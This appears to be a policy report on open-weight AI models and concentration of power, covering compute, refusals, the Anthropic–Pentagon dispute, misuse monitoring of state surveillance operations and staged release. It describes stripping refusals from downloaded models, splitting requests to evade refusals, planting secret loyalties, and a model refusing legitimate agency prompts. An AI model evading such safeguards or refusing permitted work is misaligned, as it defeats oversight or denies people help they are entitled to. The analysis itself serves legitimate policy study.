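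Widder, Whittaker and West argued in 2023 that "open" AI does little to spread power by itself. Even the most open system, they said, is expensive to train and to run for large numbers of people, so the firms that own the compute keep their advantage. They also argued that firms can use openness to entrench themselves, because outsiders adopt their standards and improve their products for free. NTIA partly agreed, warning that open weights could create a perception of competition while a few companies still controlled most of the compute and skilled staff. But it expected open weights to help smaller firms compete in selling applications, even if the market for the most advanced models hardly changed.

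Widder has since extended the argument to models that people run on their own machines. *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (Lee, Li and Widder, 2026) examines llama.cpp, a free program that lets ordinary computers run open models, partly by storing each parameter in fewer bits and therefore less precisely. The paper covers 7,681 changes that the program's maintainers accepted between March 2023 and March 2026. Independent contributors made about 65% of the changes in the earliest months and about 30% by 2026, as companies and the core team took on more of the work. By then Nvidia was making about half the changes to a component meant for any manufacturer's graphics chips, and one of its additions worked only on Nvidia chips.

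In February 2026 Hugging Face hired the core team that maintains the program. Hugging Face also runs the site from which most users download models, and it wrote much of the software that connects the site to the program. Lee and colleagues think this gives Hugging Face influence over which models people find and how soon they can run them.

This influence is much weaker than a cloud provider's. Anyone can still copy and modify the program under its licence, and Hugging Face can't switch off installed copies. The company also reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia so that no single investor would dominate it. The counts of changes show who does the work, which is only indirect evidence of who has power over users.

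Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, reaches a similar conclusion from Elinor Ostrom's research on how communities manage shared resources such as fisheries and irrigation systems. He divides AI into five layers: data, compute, models, energy, and the knowledge and tests people use to judge progress. If a community shares only the models, the owners of the data and compute keep their power, so he proposes that communities govern several layers together. One example is BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model that an open collaboration trained on a publicly funded supercomputer and then released.

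Compute is the hardest layer to share. A million people can copy the same weights without interfering with one another, but a chip running one person's job isn't available for another's, so somebody has to decide who goes first. Garrido-Merchán notes that administrators, not users, would decide this in the planned US public research resource.

Companies also seem to earn more from controlling the service than from having popular models. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face, but that American companies, which keep most of their top models closed, earn far more from the use of their models.

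The critics are right that free weights don't determine who can build the next model or who profits most from the current one, but they haven't shown that openness has no effect. A small firm that can switch to a downloaded model has more bargaining power than one whose only supplier can cut it off, even if both rent chips from the same company.

### Dependence on the supplier of free weights

Free weights can also create a new dependence. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares Chinese open models with the telecom equipment that Huawei and ZTE sold to developing countries on cheap state credit. The buyers got networks they badly needed but then found it hard to switch suppliers. When the United States decided to remove Chinese equipment from its rural networks, the approved cost rose to almost $5 billion, and the work is still unfinished six years later.

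Suppliers give the AI model away and earn money from related products and services, as Alibaba does from its cloud. K3's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement with Moonshot. In 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a data format designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had its spring 2026 model running on the day of its release. Malaysia announced a "sovereign" AI system in 2025 that ran DeepSeek's model on Huawei's chips, then withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure. Huawei has promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan, and Sharma expects those skills to tie users to its products.

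Sharma admits that the dependence is still shallow. Moving a Chinese model to American chips takes days, and a ministry that dislikes its supplier can retrain on an American model next quarter. Developers in Southeast Asia mix Chinese and American models to avoid relying on either country. Telecom equipment is far harder to replace, so for now the comparison is more useful as a warning about future dependence than as a description of current conditions.

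A model's supplier has the most leverage over future releases, because it can withhold them. How much withholding them harms users depends on what they use the model for. A translation service can keep using an old model for years, while a team defending computer networks would be at a disadvantage within months because attackers will have newer models.

### Uses that need only a threshold of ability

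The best counterargument is that many uses of power don't need 50,000 copies of a model. Once a model is good enough for the job, a better model or more copies add little. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling. For example, programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and further progress hardly matters to their users. When the leaders reach a ceiling, their advantage stops growing and others can catch up.

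Extra compute can stop improving a model's results well short of a perfect score. On HealthBench, a test of medical conversations, AISI found that every model levelled off within its usual token budget. Extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an attack, and helps little when the agent gets no useful feedback.

In a recent investigation of an intrusion into its systems, Hugging Face couldn't make enough progress with closed models. Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* reports that the company turned to a compressed version of GLM-5.2, which helped it work out how the attackers got in. Hugging Face needed one model that could do the job and that it could run itself, and a larger company's chips would not have made the answer more useful.

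The reply fails for work whose value grows with its volume, and for direct competition. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a small lead in trading or a court case can bring a large reward.

| Use of AI | What decides the outcome | Do open weights make actors roughly equal? |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining whether an order is lawful | Whether the model is good enough | Yes |
| Working out how one break-in happened | Whether the model is good enough, and access to the logs | Yes, for whoever holds the logs |
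| Breaking into one poorly defended system | Whether the model is good enough, then running time | Largely |
| Watching a whole population | Number of copies, and access to records | No |
| Replacing most of a civil service | Number of copies, and legal authority | No |
| Automating AI research | Number of copies, and chips for experiments | No |
| Winning a persuasion campaign or lawsuit against a well-equipped opponent | Being better than the opponent | Only if resources are also similar |

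Most of what a would-be autocrat wants from AI is in the lower half of the table, because replacing thousands of reluctant officials takes a lot of labour. Several ways of resisting are in the upper half. For example, a civil servant may need only one capable model to find out that an instruction is illegal, and can then refuse it.

A use can also move down the table when the other side has AI. One competent legal argument may be enough to win a case, but not if a richer opponent uses AI to file a thousand motions that need answers. Looking for a secret loyalty in a model is a contest from the start, because the better someone has hidden it, the better the auditor's tools have to be.

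## Developer refusals and terms of use

An actor with a million chips still needs a model that will carry out its requests. A developer can train its model to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, and can publish that rule so that outsiders can check whether the model follows it. The developer can also write matching limits into its contracts with governments.

If an official asks a closed model to plan the arrest of opposition legislators before a vote, the model should recognise the request and decline. If it doesn't, a separate filter may block the answer. The developer can then close the account or end the contract. Davidson and colleagues want similar rules for AI that does research, so that a model helping to build its successor would refuse to get round the company's security. They accept that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to taking power, but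 argue that no leader acting alone could remove technically enforced contract terms. They also suggest that some leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. If so, an obstacle that a determined plotter could overcome might still deter others.

### What remains in a downloaded model

Anthropic's commercial version of Claude has three layers of protection, which the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that detect harmful activity and sometimes intervene, and requires users to accept a usage policy. A developer may also leave dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Most of these protections depend on the developer running the service:

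| Layer | What happens to it once the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Contract or usage policy | A licence can repeat the terms, but the developer can't see most breaches or cut anyone off |
| Account bans | They disappear, because users need no account |
| External filters | Anyone running the model can leave them out |
| Trained refusals | They come with the download, but users can remove them |
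| Knowledge left out of training | It stays missing until someone teaches it to the model |

Restoring knowledge that a model lacks is harder than removing its refusals, because the user has to find the material and then train the model on it.

### Research on lasting safeguards

Models acquire most of their core knowledge from trillions of tokens of text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. Removing that knowledge later is difficult, so researchers have tried filtering it out of the text beforehand. Casper and colleagues report that filtering can greatly reduce what a model knows about subjects related to biological weapons. It can also make the model resist attempts to teach it harmful behaviour from a few examples. O'Brien and others introduced a filter in 2025 that used less than 1% as much compute as training the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

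Filtering training data has produced uneven results. Wallace and others found that it didn't work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Differences in method may explain this, but developers often don't disclose how much data they removed, which makes the results hard to compare. A developer may also not learn that a filter has failed until the end of a long training run.

On the evidence so far, filtering training data works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not give lasting protection when it targets narrow scientific topics, and it does not instil behaviours such as refusing harmful requests. Casper and colleagues leave open whether it can separate skills that share the same knowledge, such as attacking and defending computer networks. Models can also infer the removed facts from hints scattered through the remaining text.

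Modular training is a newer approach. Broadly, the developer trains a model so that one kind of knowledge ends up in a separate part, which the developer could leave out of a public release. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic described its research with the company AE Studio on such methods as promising but cited no results.

Neither approach looks able to prevent a model from helping with a power grab. A company's customer-service model doesn't need to know how to culture a virus, so its developer can leave that out without making the model much less useful. But a coup takes planning, persuasion, scheduling and drafting official documents, and a model that was bad at those things would be useless to most offices. Leaving out the history of coups wouldn't help much either, since a model that plans well could work out much of what it needed from general knowledge of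 armies and governments.

Whether a request is legitimate often depends on who is making it and why. An order dismissing forty officials could have the same wording in an ordinary reorganisation as at the start of a purge. The model has to distinguish these cases from context and refuse the illegitimate request, and filtering does not protect this kind of behaviour.

Filtering might still remove the knowledge needed for specialised parts of a plot, such as weapons design. A developer could also leave out knowledge of how to train AI models, which would make it harder to use an open model to plant a secret loyalty. But this would make the model less useful to the many people who use open models for AI research, and it wouldn't hinder an executive who had a better model in-house.

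### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in 2026 showed how hard it is to hold a government to contract limits. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and had a dedicated version, Claude Gov, from March 2025. By January 2026, Anthropic's usage policy for military work allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both banned uses would help a leader rule without the cooperation of soldiers and officials, though the bans aren't rules against coups.

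Claude Gov is a closed model, but once it was on government systems, Anthropic had little more control over it than it would have over a downloaded open-weight model. According to the California district court, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitoring tool recorded risk scores, but Anthropic could not read them and the tool could not block anything. The bans on surveillance and autonomous warfare existed only in the contract. Anthropic's only other means of control were the behaviour it had trained into the model and its ability to withhold future versions.

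In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that Claude had "exquisite capabilities" but that other suppliers had never raised such concerns. He gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep compromised technology out of government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats conflicted, since one treated the company as a danger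 to national security and the other treated it as essential. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase them out. Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March.

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. It accepted use of its models for "all lawful purposes" but kept them on cloud servers, where it runs its own filters and has security-cleared staff involved. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they stood at signing, so later changes to the law wouldn't loosen its limits. Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026) pointed out that the deal did not explicitly ban collecting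 Americans' publicly available information. On 2 March OpenAI announced added wording that bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies.

OpenAI considers these protections stronger than those in Anthropic's original contract. It is judging its own deal, but its claim is reasonable when it comes to enforcement, because a company that runs the servers can check for breaches that Anthropic had no way to see.

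### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Anthropic won in the first, in California, where Judge Rita Lin ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising it. By then the government had backed away from its claim that Anthropic could access Claude after deployment. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. Lin noted that officials had kept discussing work with Anthropic on Mythos, which was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

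On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the parallel designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The statute before the appeals court covers "any person", while the one before Lin concerns sabotage by "an adversary". Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, relied partly on the restrictions that Anthropic trains into Claude, which had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users. He also cited a disagreement over whether the contract allowed the use of Claude in a military operation overseas, although Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic had no objection to that use.

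The D.C. Circuit majority decided that a supplier can be a supply-chain risk without intending harm. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the judges took "manipulate" to mean only skilfully arranging or controlling something. CCIA, a technology trade association that backed Anthropic in court, warns that the government could now use the law to coerce suppliers. Judge Karen Henderson dissented on the same point. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) quotes her as saying that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

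The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. In the extract reprinted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), Katsas writes that Anthropic had campaigned for limits on AI since its founding, but that the Pentagon acted against it only when contract talks failed.

The government's worry about reliability is partly justified, because commanders need to know whether a system will work when they use it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas set aside the fear of a remote kill switch and said that the model would still be unpredictable. But unpredictability is a reason for caution about every current model, including those of the suppliers that accepted the Pentagon's terms.

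On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

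If the September ruling stands, officials will have grounds to exclude a company that trains limits into its model and insists on them in its contract. The ruling doesn't forbid such limits, but developers will have a reason to avoid them when they sell to the government. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports Anthropic's argument that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. Even if nobody published any weights, a contract could restrain a head of state only if that leader's own government agreed to sign it.

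### A government with its own copy

A government that holds a model's weights can use the model without negotiating a usage policy, and nobody can withdraw it. CSET's *OpenAI’s Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025) points to a WIRED article on the US military and its contractors' interest in gpt-oss, which they could adapt and run offline on secure systems. Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues that a government with the weights no longer depends on the supplier's policies, finances or staff.

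OpenAI says its models can't power fully autonomous weapons under its contract with the government, because such weapons would need a model running on the device itself and OpenAI supplies only a cloud service. The government could avoid the contract's limits by running gpt-oss on its own equipment, without OpenAI's filters or staff and without a contract that preserves the legal standards of February 2026. Statutes, courts and the department's internal rules would still restrict what it may do, although the department's leaders can rewrite the internal rules.

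A government that runs its own copy of an open-weight model also doesn't need to tell anyone what it wants from the model. Because Anthropic objected, the public learned that the Pentagon wanted the limits on Claude removed. If the Pentagon had instead removed the refusals from a downloaded model on a classified network, no outside company would have been in a position to object.

Grogan's argument is weaker where the government wants the best available model. He believes open models have already reached the frontier, but the measured lag suggests they have not. If gpt-oss had been an adequate substitute, Hegseth would have had little reason to threaten to compel Anthropic to supply Claude. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* adds that retraining people who had come to rely on Claude would take much longer than the six months allowed for removing it. A model's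 quality and the difficulty of replacing it both give its developer some bargaining power.

Refusal gives a developer the least power over tasks that an older model can do. Mass surveillance depends more on records and the number of copies of a model than on using the newest one, so an offline open model might be enough. Autonomous weapons need more reliability than Anthropic thought Claude had, and an older open model would probably make more mistakes. That might deter a cautious army, but it might not deter a leader willing to accept the mistakes.

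### What refusals still do

Refusals in closed models matter most during the months before an open model catches up. Suppose every closed provider refuses to help a plotter break into a military network. The plotter can wait four to seven months for an open model with similar hacking capabilities, which is a short time for a head of state with years left in office. But by then the network's defenders may have a newer closed model, in which case the plotter would no longer have the advantage those capabilities would have brought earlier.

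That delay matters in direct contests. But if an existing open model already does the work well enough, such as drafting orders or sorting messages, a refusal only leads the user to switch models.

Refusals are also a weak safeguard against the people who run AI companies, who may be able to use versions of their own models that were never trained to refuse.

### When refusals get in defenders' way

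A plotter can remove the refusals from an open model, while people who follow the rules may find that a closed model refuses to help them. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The California court record indicates that Anthropic worked with the agency's suppliers to fix the problem, and contains no sign that the agency suspected bad faith.

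A model that refused every request connected with coups would also refuse people trying to defend against them. An election official might want to rehearse the response to an attempted takeover and ask the model for a realistic plan of attack. An auditor might need to build a model with a secret loyalty to test whether a detection tool works.

Defenders whom a closed model refuses could use an open model, as the plotter does, but they would lose the lead that the best closed model could have given them. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by refusing only a narrow range of requests and making exceptions for users they have checked. They then have to decide who counts as a defender, which gives them considerable power.

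Anthropic disputes the claim, made in technology companies' joint letter on open weights, that more access favours defenders. It thinks more access is at least as likely to favour attackers. Its main example is biology, where AI might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while developing a defence would take years.

Helping people recognise and refuse an unlawful order involves nothing that a sensible developer would forbid, so lessons about refusals in biology apply poorly to coups. Refusals mainly hinder auditors and security teams, who need the strongest models to try out what an attacker might do.

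## Monitoring how models are used

Refusals apply to one request at a time, so a user can get around them by rewording a request or splitting a job into harmless-looking parts. A developer that monitors whole accounts can work out what the parts add up to, ban the user and warn others. Monitoring only works while requests pass through the developer's own service.

### What the developer of a closed model can see

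The developer receives every prompt, uploaded file and answer, along with the user's registration details, network address, hours of activity and volume of use. Small details can expose a deceptive user. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes accounts that wrote emails on behalf of a Hong Kong consultancy. The users wrote prompts in the simplified Chinese characters used in mainland China, kept mainland office hours and hid their location.

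A single prompt seldom proves abuse, because a request to translate a text or fix code may be innocent. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that the company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour. When it is confident of abuse, it bans the accounts, shares identifying details with other companies and publishes some of the cases. OpenAI reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025. Developers also warn each other, and OpenAI's warning about a banned user who had returned led Anthropic to discover a covert political campaign in Kenya.

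The developer usually can't follow its model's output once it leaves the service, or see what a user does with other models. The user may not be the account holder. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who spent about three weeks using an access key stolen from another organisation. Published cases are only those that a company caught and chose to disclose, so they don't show the share of misuse that monitoring catches.

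### Three state-linked cases

In October 2025 someone linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister that month. The model refused. About two weeks later the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports the user asked it to edit described 300 operators in one province and more than 100 tactics for silencing critics. OpenAI banned the account, searched for a hashtag named in the progress report and found it on several platforms. Hardly anyone had seen the posts, and the YouTube videos had fewer than ten views each.

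The second case involved 16 accounts, which Anthropic traced to two units associated with Iran's paramilitary and domestic security forces. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse 155,216 tweets and pick out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other had Claude build a browser extension that posed as a prayer-times tool while collecting people's identities from social networks. Both units supplied data to a central system that held a file on each person's beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts. Anthropic banned all 16 accounts. Claude had refused explicit requests to profile people, but it had fulfilled many of the requests for surveillance software.

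In Mali, a single subscriber, probably an independent consultant, used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. It covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks, recognises people by voice when they change SIM, and flags those who use encryption. One component writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number, and the subscriber had Claude remove its warrant requirement. Anthropic banned the account, but the platform kept working because the agency runs it on its own premises with a local language model.

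Monitoring is more effective when it catches a project early. In June 2026 Anthropic banned an account that was building a commercial system to profile social media users in Iran and the Gulf. The project was still a pilot, and Anthropic found no evidence that anyone had used its later stages against real targets.

### The same official with a downloaded model

Suppose the Chinese official had done all the planning and paperwork on a downloaded model, running on the police force's own machines.

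| Signal | What OpenAI could learn from it | What remains when the police run the model |
|---|---|---|
| Registration and network address | Likely location, links to other accounts | Nothing, because there is no account |
| Prompts and uploaded reports | Targets, tactics, staffing | Nothing, unless someone leaks the files |
| Hours and volume of use | Working pattern, size of the effort | Nothing |
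| Refused requests | Early warning of a plan | Nothing, and the police can remove the refusals |
| Posts and fake accounts | Confirmation that the campaign went ahead | Still visible to social media companies and researchers |

The public posts would be harder to interpret without the prompts, since OpenAI learned which hashtag to look for only from the official's report. Outsiders can still find some campaigns on their own. In 2023 Meta attributed a large network of fake accounts to people associated with Chinese law enforcement, and Voice of America reported a flood of fake obituaries for a living dissident.

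Unlike propaganda, surveillance leaves no public evidence. A Malian whose phone number is on a watch list has no way of knowing it, and neither does a researcher abroad. Losing the developer's records therefore matters more when a state uses AI to read people's messages or plan arrests than when it uses AI to publish propaganda.

NTIA's *Geopolitical Considerations* (2024) reports OpenAI's argument that it could not have disrupted state-linked hackers if the weights of its leading models had been public, because the hackers would have run the models themselves. NTIA pointed out that the hackers had used closed models even though open ones were available.

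That is still partly true. Iranian propagandists used foreign phone numbers and VPNs, which disguise a user's location, to reach Claude from a country where Anthropic blocks it. But they have less reason to take that risk as open models improve. None of the surveillance cases Anthropic published involved its strongest model classes, Fable and Mythos, so an open model some months behind could probably do much of the same work. The Malian agency's consultant needed Claude to write its software, but the agency can already run that software without Claude.

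### Evidence that states run open models themselves

Most of the evidence comes from China, whose army publishes many of its requests to suppliers. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) identifies dozens of procurement documents from a six-month period that called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. These are a tiny share of the total, since the army's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day.

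McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of the Chinese army's AI-related documents from the past three years. In one, the army requested a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems. In another, from May 2025, a military laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research with versions of DeepSeek and Qwen. Most of the chip requests were for equipment on the army's own premises, and a few were for cloud services.

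A military unit's request to suppliers for a system doesn't show that anyone delivered it or that soldiers use it, and McFaul and Bresnick say the documents can't show the scale of adoption. Reuters could not verify all the tenders that Cheung analysed, according to an article in the Taipei Times (2025). The security company Recorded Future (2025) concluded that Chinese military intelligence has very likely adapted open models, but it relied largely on patents, research papers and procurement records, which have similar limits.

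The evidence on police use is weaker. Cheung and Lau report that forces are trying DeepSeek for video surveillance, combining case data and writing incident reports. They say most of these projects are pilots and officers mainly use the model for drafting documents and other basic tasks. The book they cite for this came out in 2024, before the 2025 wave of adoption, so it is weak evidence of current practice. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek* suggests that some local governments adopted the model mainly for publicity.

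The official who used ChatGPT also reported that police teams in one province had experimented with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. OpenAI couldn't confirm this. The reports were written for the official's superiors, so the official may have exaggerated but had no obvious reason to mislead OpenAI.

The clearest example of a working system is in Mali, although the account comes only from Anthropic and doesn't identify the local model. These sources make it very likely that security agencies want models they can run themselves and that some already have them. They don't show how much the agencies depend on those models, and they provide little evidence about governments that publish no tenders and whose contractors never used a monitored service.

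### What could replace the lost signals

Cloud companies could check who rents large numbers of chips and report suspicious customers. They would know who the customer is and how much computing it bought, but not necessarily what it asked the model. MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that US law can reach the big cloud companies and download sites, but not offshore facilities. Such checks would catch some private groups, but not a head of state who uses government data centres, and a foreign army can rent through an intermediary. One Chinese military request from July 2024 required the supplier to provide Nvidia chips that were under US export controls.

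Records of chip purchases and electricity use can reveal a large installation but are much less useful for finding a small one. At about 700 watts each, the sixteen H100s that the laboratory wanted would draw 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a home charger for an electric car. chinatechnosphere's *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM* describes a 130-billion-parameter military model that needs about six Huawei chips. These records could therefore expose an attempt by a private company or a government to replace most of a civil service with AI, but not a few officers planning a coup. A head of state controls the customs service and may control the electricity company, so foreign governments and chip suppliers would have to raise the alarm about an attempt by the government.

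Publishing government contracts helps reveal how states use AI, but not how private groups do. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* recommends that researchers keep monitoring Chinese military tenders to detect early signs of deployment. But an agency that downloads a free model doesn't need a contract for it. The records would show only the chips and any outside help, and a leader could hide those by classifying the contracts.

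A legislature could require agencies to log every request to an AI system and let independent auditors read the logs. This would constrain a head of state more directly than any check on suppliers, as long as the auditors had security clearance and the leader could not dismiss them. Such rules can be easy to remove. In the Malian case, the platform originally required a warrant for dossiers, and one consultant had the requirement removed. Officials could also run a second copy of the model on machines the auditors don't know about, and a private group planning a crime would keep no logs.

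Whistleblowers can expose both governments and private groups, and they can explain what a system is for, which chip invoices don't show. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories used a brochure from leaked Colombian military files to describe a surveillance product. Three years later Anthropic found that the system it had caught at the pilot stage closely matched that brochure. But the more work AI does, the fewer people know enough to blow the whistle. Anthropic reports that a Chinese unit gathering intelligence on religious groups once employed many teams of analysts and is now a single office, which uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month. The Malian platform needed one consultant instead of the team of engineers a conventional project would have needed, any of whom might have objected.

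Outputs can also reveal an operation, whoever runs it. Anthropic connected about 70 supposedly independent news sites partly because they shared hosting, and the sites had once published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. Careful operators can remove some of these clues. One network of scammers asked ChatGPT to take out the long dashes that many readers associate with AI writing. Outsiders also cannot examine outputs that never leave a government office, such as arrest lists and dossiers.

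### Who watches the developer?

Monitoring gives a developer detailed knowledge of its users and some power over them. Anthropic reconstructed a Chinese operation to recruit informants in Syria, including the messages the operation sent. It has also banned operations that favoured or were linked to political groups out of power. One spread fake news in favour of Bangladesh's Awami League, which lost power in 2024. Another, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition movement, impersonated a real activist. Both used deception, so the bans are easy to defend, but a private company decided what counted as abuse and whom to tell about it. An executive seeking political power could use the same records to find out what rivals, journalists and officials were planning.

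Monitoring also covers some users better than others. Anthropic noticed Iranian and Chinese security officials because they used ordinary accounts, but it could not see the prompts in the Pentagon's own deployment of Claude. A government powerful enough to negotiate such an arrangement can escape monitoring without using an open-weight model, so developer monitoring was never a reliable check on the head of state of the developer's own country.

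Laws could reduce the developer's power over ordinary users, for example by requiring a warrant before a company gives prompts to the government, limiting how long it keeps them, and letting an outside body review bans. People who run a model locally avoid the developer's monitoring and bans altogether, which is valuable to activists as well as to the agencies that pursue them. But a security ministry can afford the hardware for the strongest open models more easily than most citizens can, so unless something else changes, it can avoid monitoring that most of the public is still subject to.

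## Restricted access and staged release

Besides monitoring users, a developer can choose who gets access in the first place. Under structured access, approved users reach a model through a controlled service and never receive its weights, so the developer can limit what they do and cut them off later. This keeps dangerous capabilities from criminals, hostile states and private plotters, but it also gives whoever runs the service power over who else gets those capabilities.

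### Nobody, one actor, several or everyone

Davidson and colleagues compare four possibilities for any dangerous capability: nobody has it, one actor has it, several trusted actors have it, or everyone has it. They most firmly reject giving it to one actor. Giving it to everyone does most to prevent exclusive access, but it also arms terrorists and foreign adversaries. Withholding it from everyone works only if the safeguards are impossible to get round, since otherwise anyone who gets round them could have it alone. For capabilities too dangerous to publish, that leaves several trusted actors who can watch one another, though Davidson and colleagues think most capabilities are harmless enough to make public.

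Their advice differs by capability, and so does the effect of an open-weight release:

| Capability | Who should have it, according to Davidson and colleagues | What changes if an open-weight model has it |
|---|---|---|
| Military research | Few people, with several government bodies overseeing them | Anyone can get design help, but building weapons still takes factories and materials |
| Hacking | Those who secure critical systems first, then more people | Attackers and defenders get it on the same day |
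| AI research | Employees, auditors and evaluators | Outside auditors gain, but executives may still have a better model and more chips |
| Strategy | The public, wherever possible | The release does what the advice recommends |

Defenders need to find security flaws before attackers do. But a defender who finds one could exploit it instead of reporting it, so several parties should monitor the work. Inside an AI company, the first defenders to get access should not include executives or the staff who train models, because these people are well placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model.

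For strategy, the main exception is persuasion so powerful that giving everyone access would be destabilising. Even then, Davidson and colleagues want board members, auditors, all political parties and foreign governments to have the same access as the head of state and the company's executives. Trusted people without access to a capability should at least see the logs of how others use it.

A developer that publishes weights can't follow this advice row by row, because a general-purpose model has all four capabilities. Tse and colleagues point out that published weights reach every kind of user, and the developer can't exclude any of them.

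### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview, then its strongest model, generally available. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a restricted release. Anthropic gave access to its model to eleven launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Participants were to use the model to find and fix flaws in their own systems and in open-source software, and to share what they learned where they could. Anthropic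 offered up to $100 million in free use, after which partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, about eight times the price of Kimi K3.

Anthropic widened the programme in stages. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water and healthcare. The main criterion was how many people an attack could affect. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack on their code could affect more than 100 million people, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency also got access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). In October Anthropic moved the members into a programme with three levels of access, which security teams can apply to join.

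Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a more limited kind of access, introduced in August. Business customers can have the newer Mythos 5 scan their code, and they receive a list of flaws and suggested patches, but they can't give the model their own instructions. This helps protect more organizations without spreading the ability to attack. But it does little to spread power, because a hospital that receives patches this way depends on Anthropic to keep supplying them.

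### What critics said

*The coup that arrived early*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats Mythos as the first real case of exclusive access and points out that the likeliest coup leaders are people whose positions let them demand such access without raising alarm. That description fits Anthropic's executives better than its partners, since the company had the model first and chose who would get it next. The partners fit less well because dozens of organisations had the model at once and a rival quickly caught up. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that within a month GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated corporate attack in two of ten attempts, against three of ten for Mythos.

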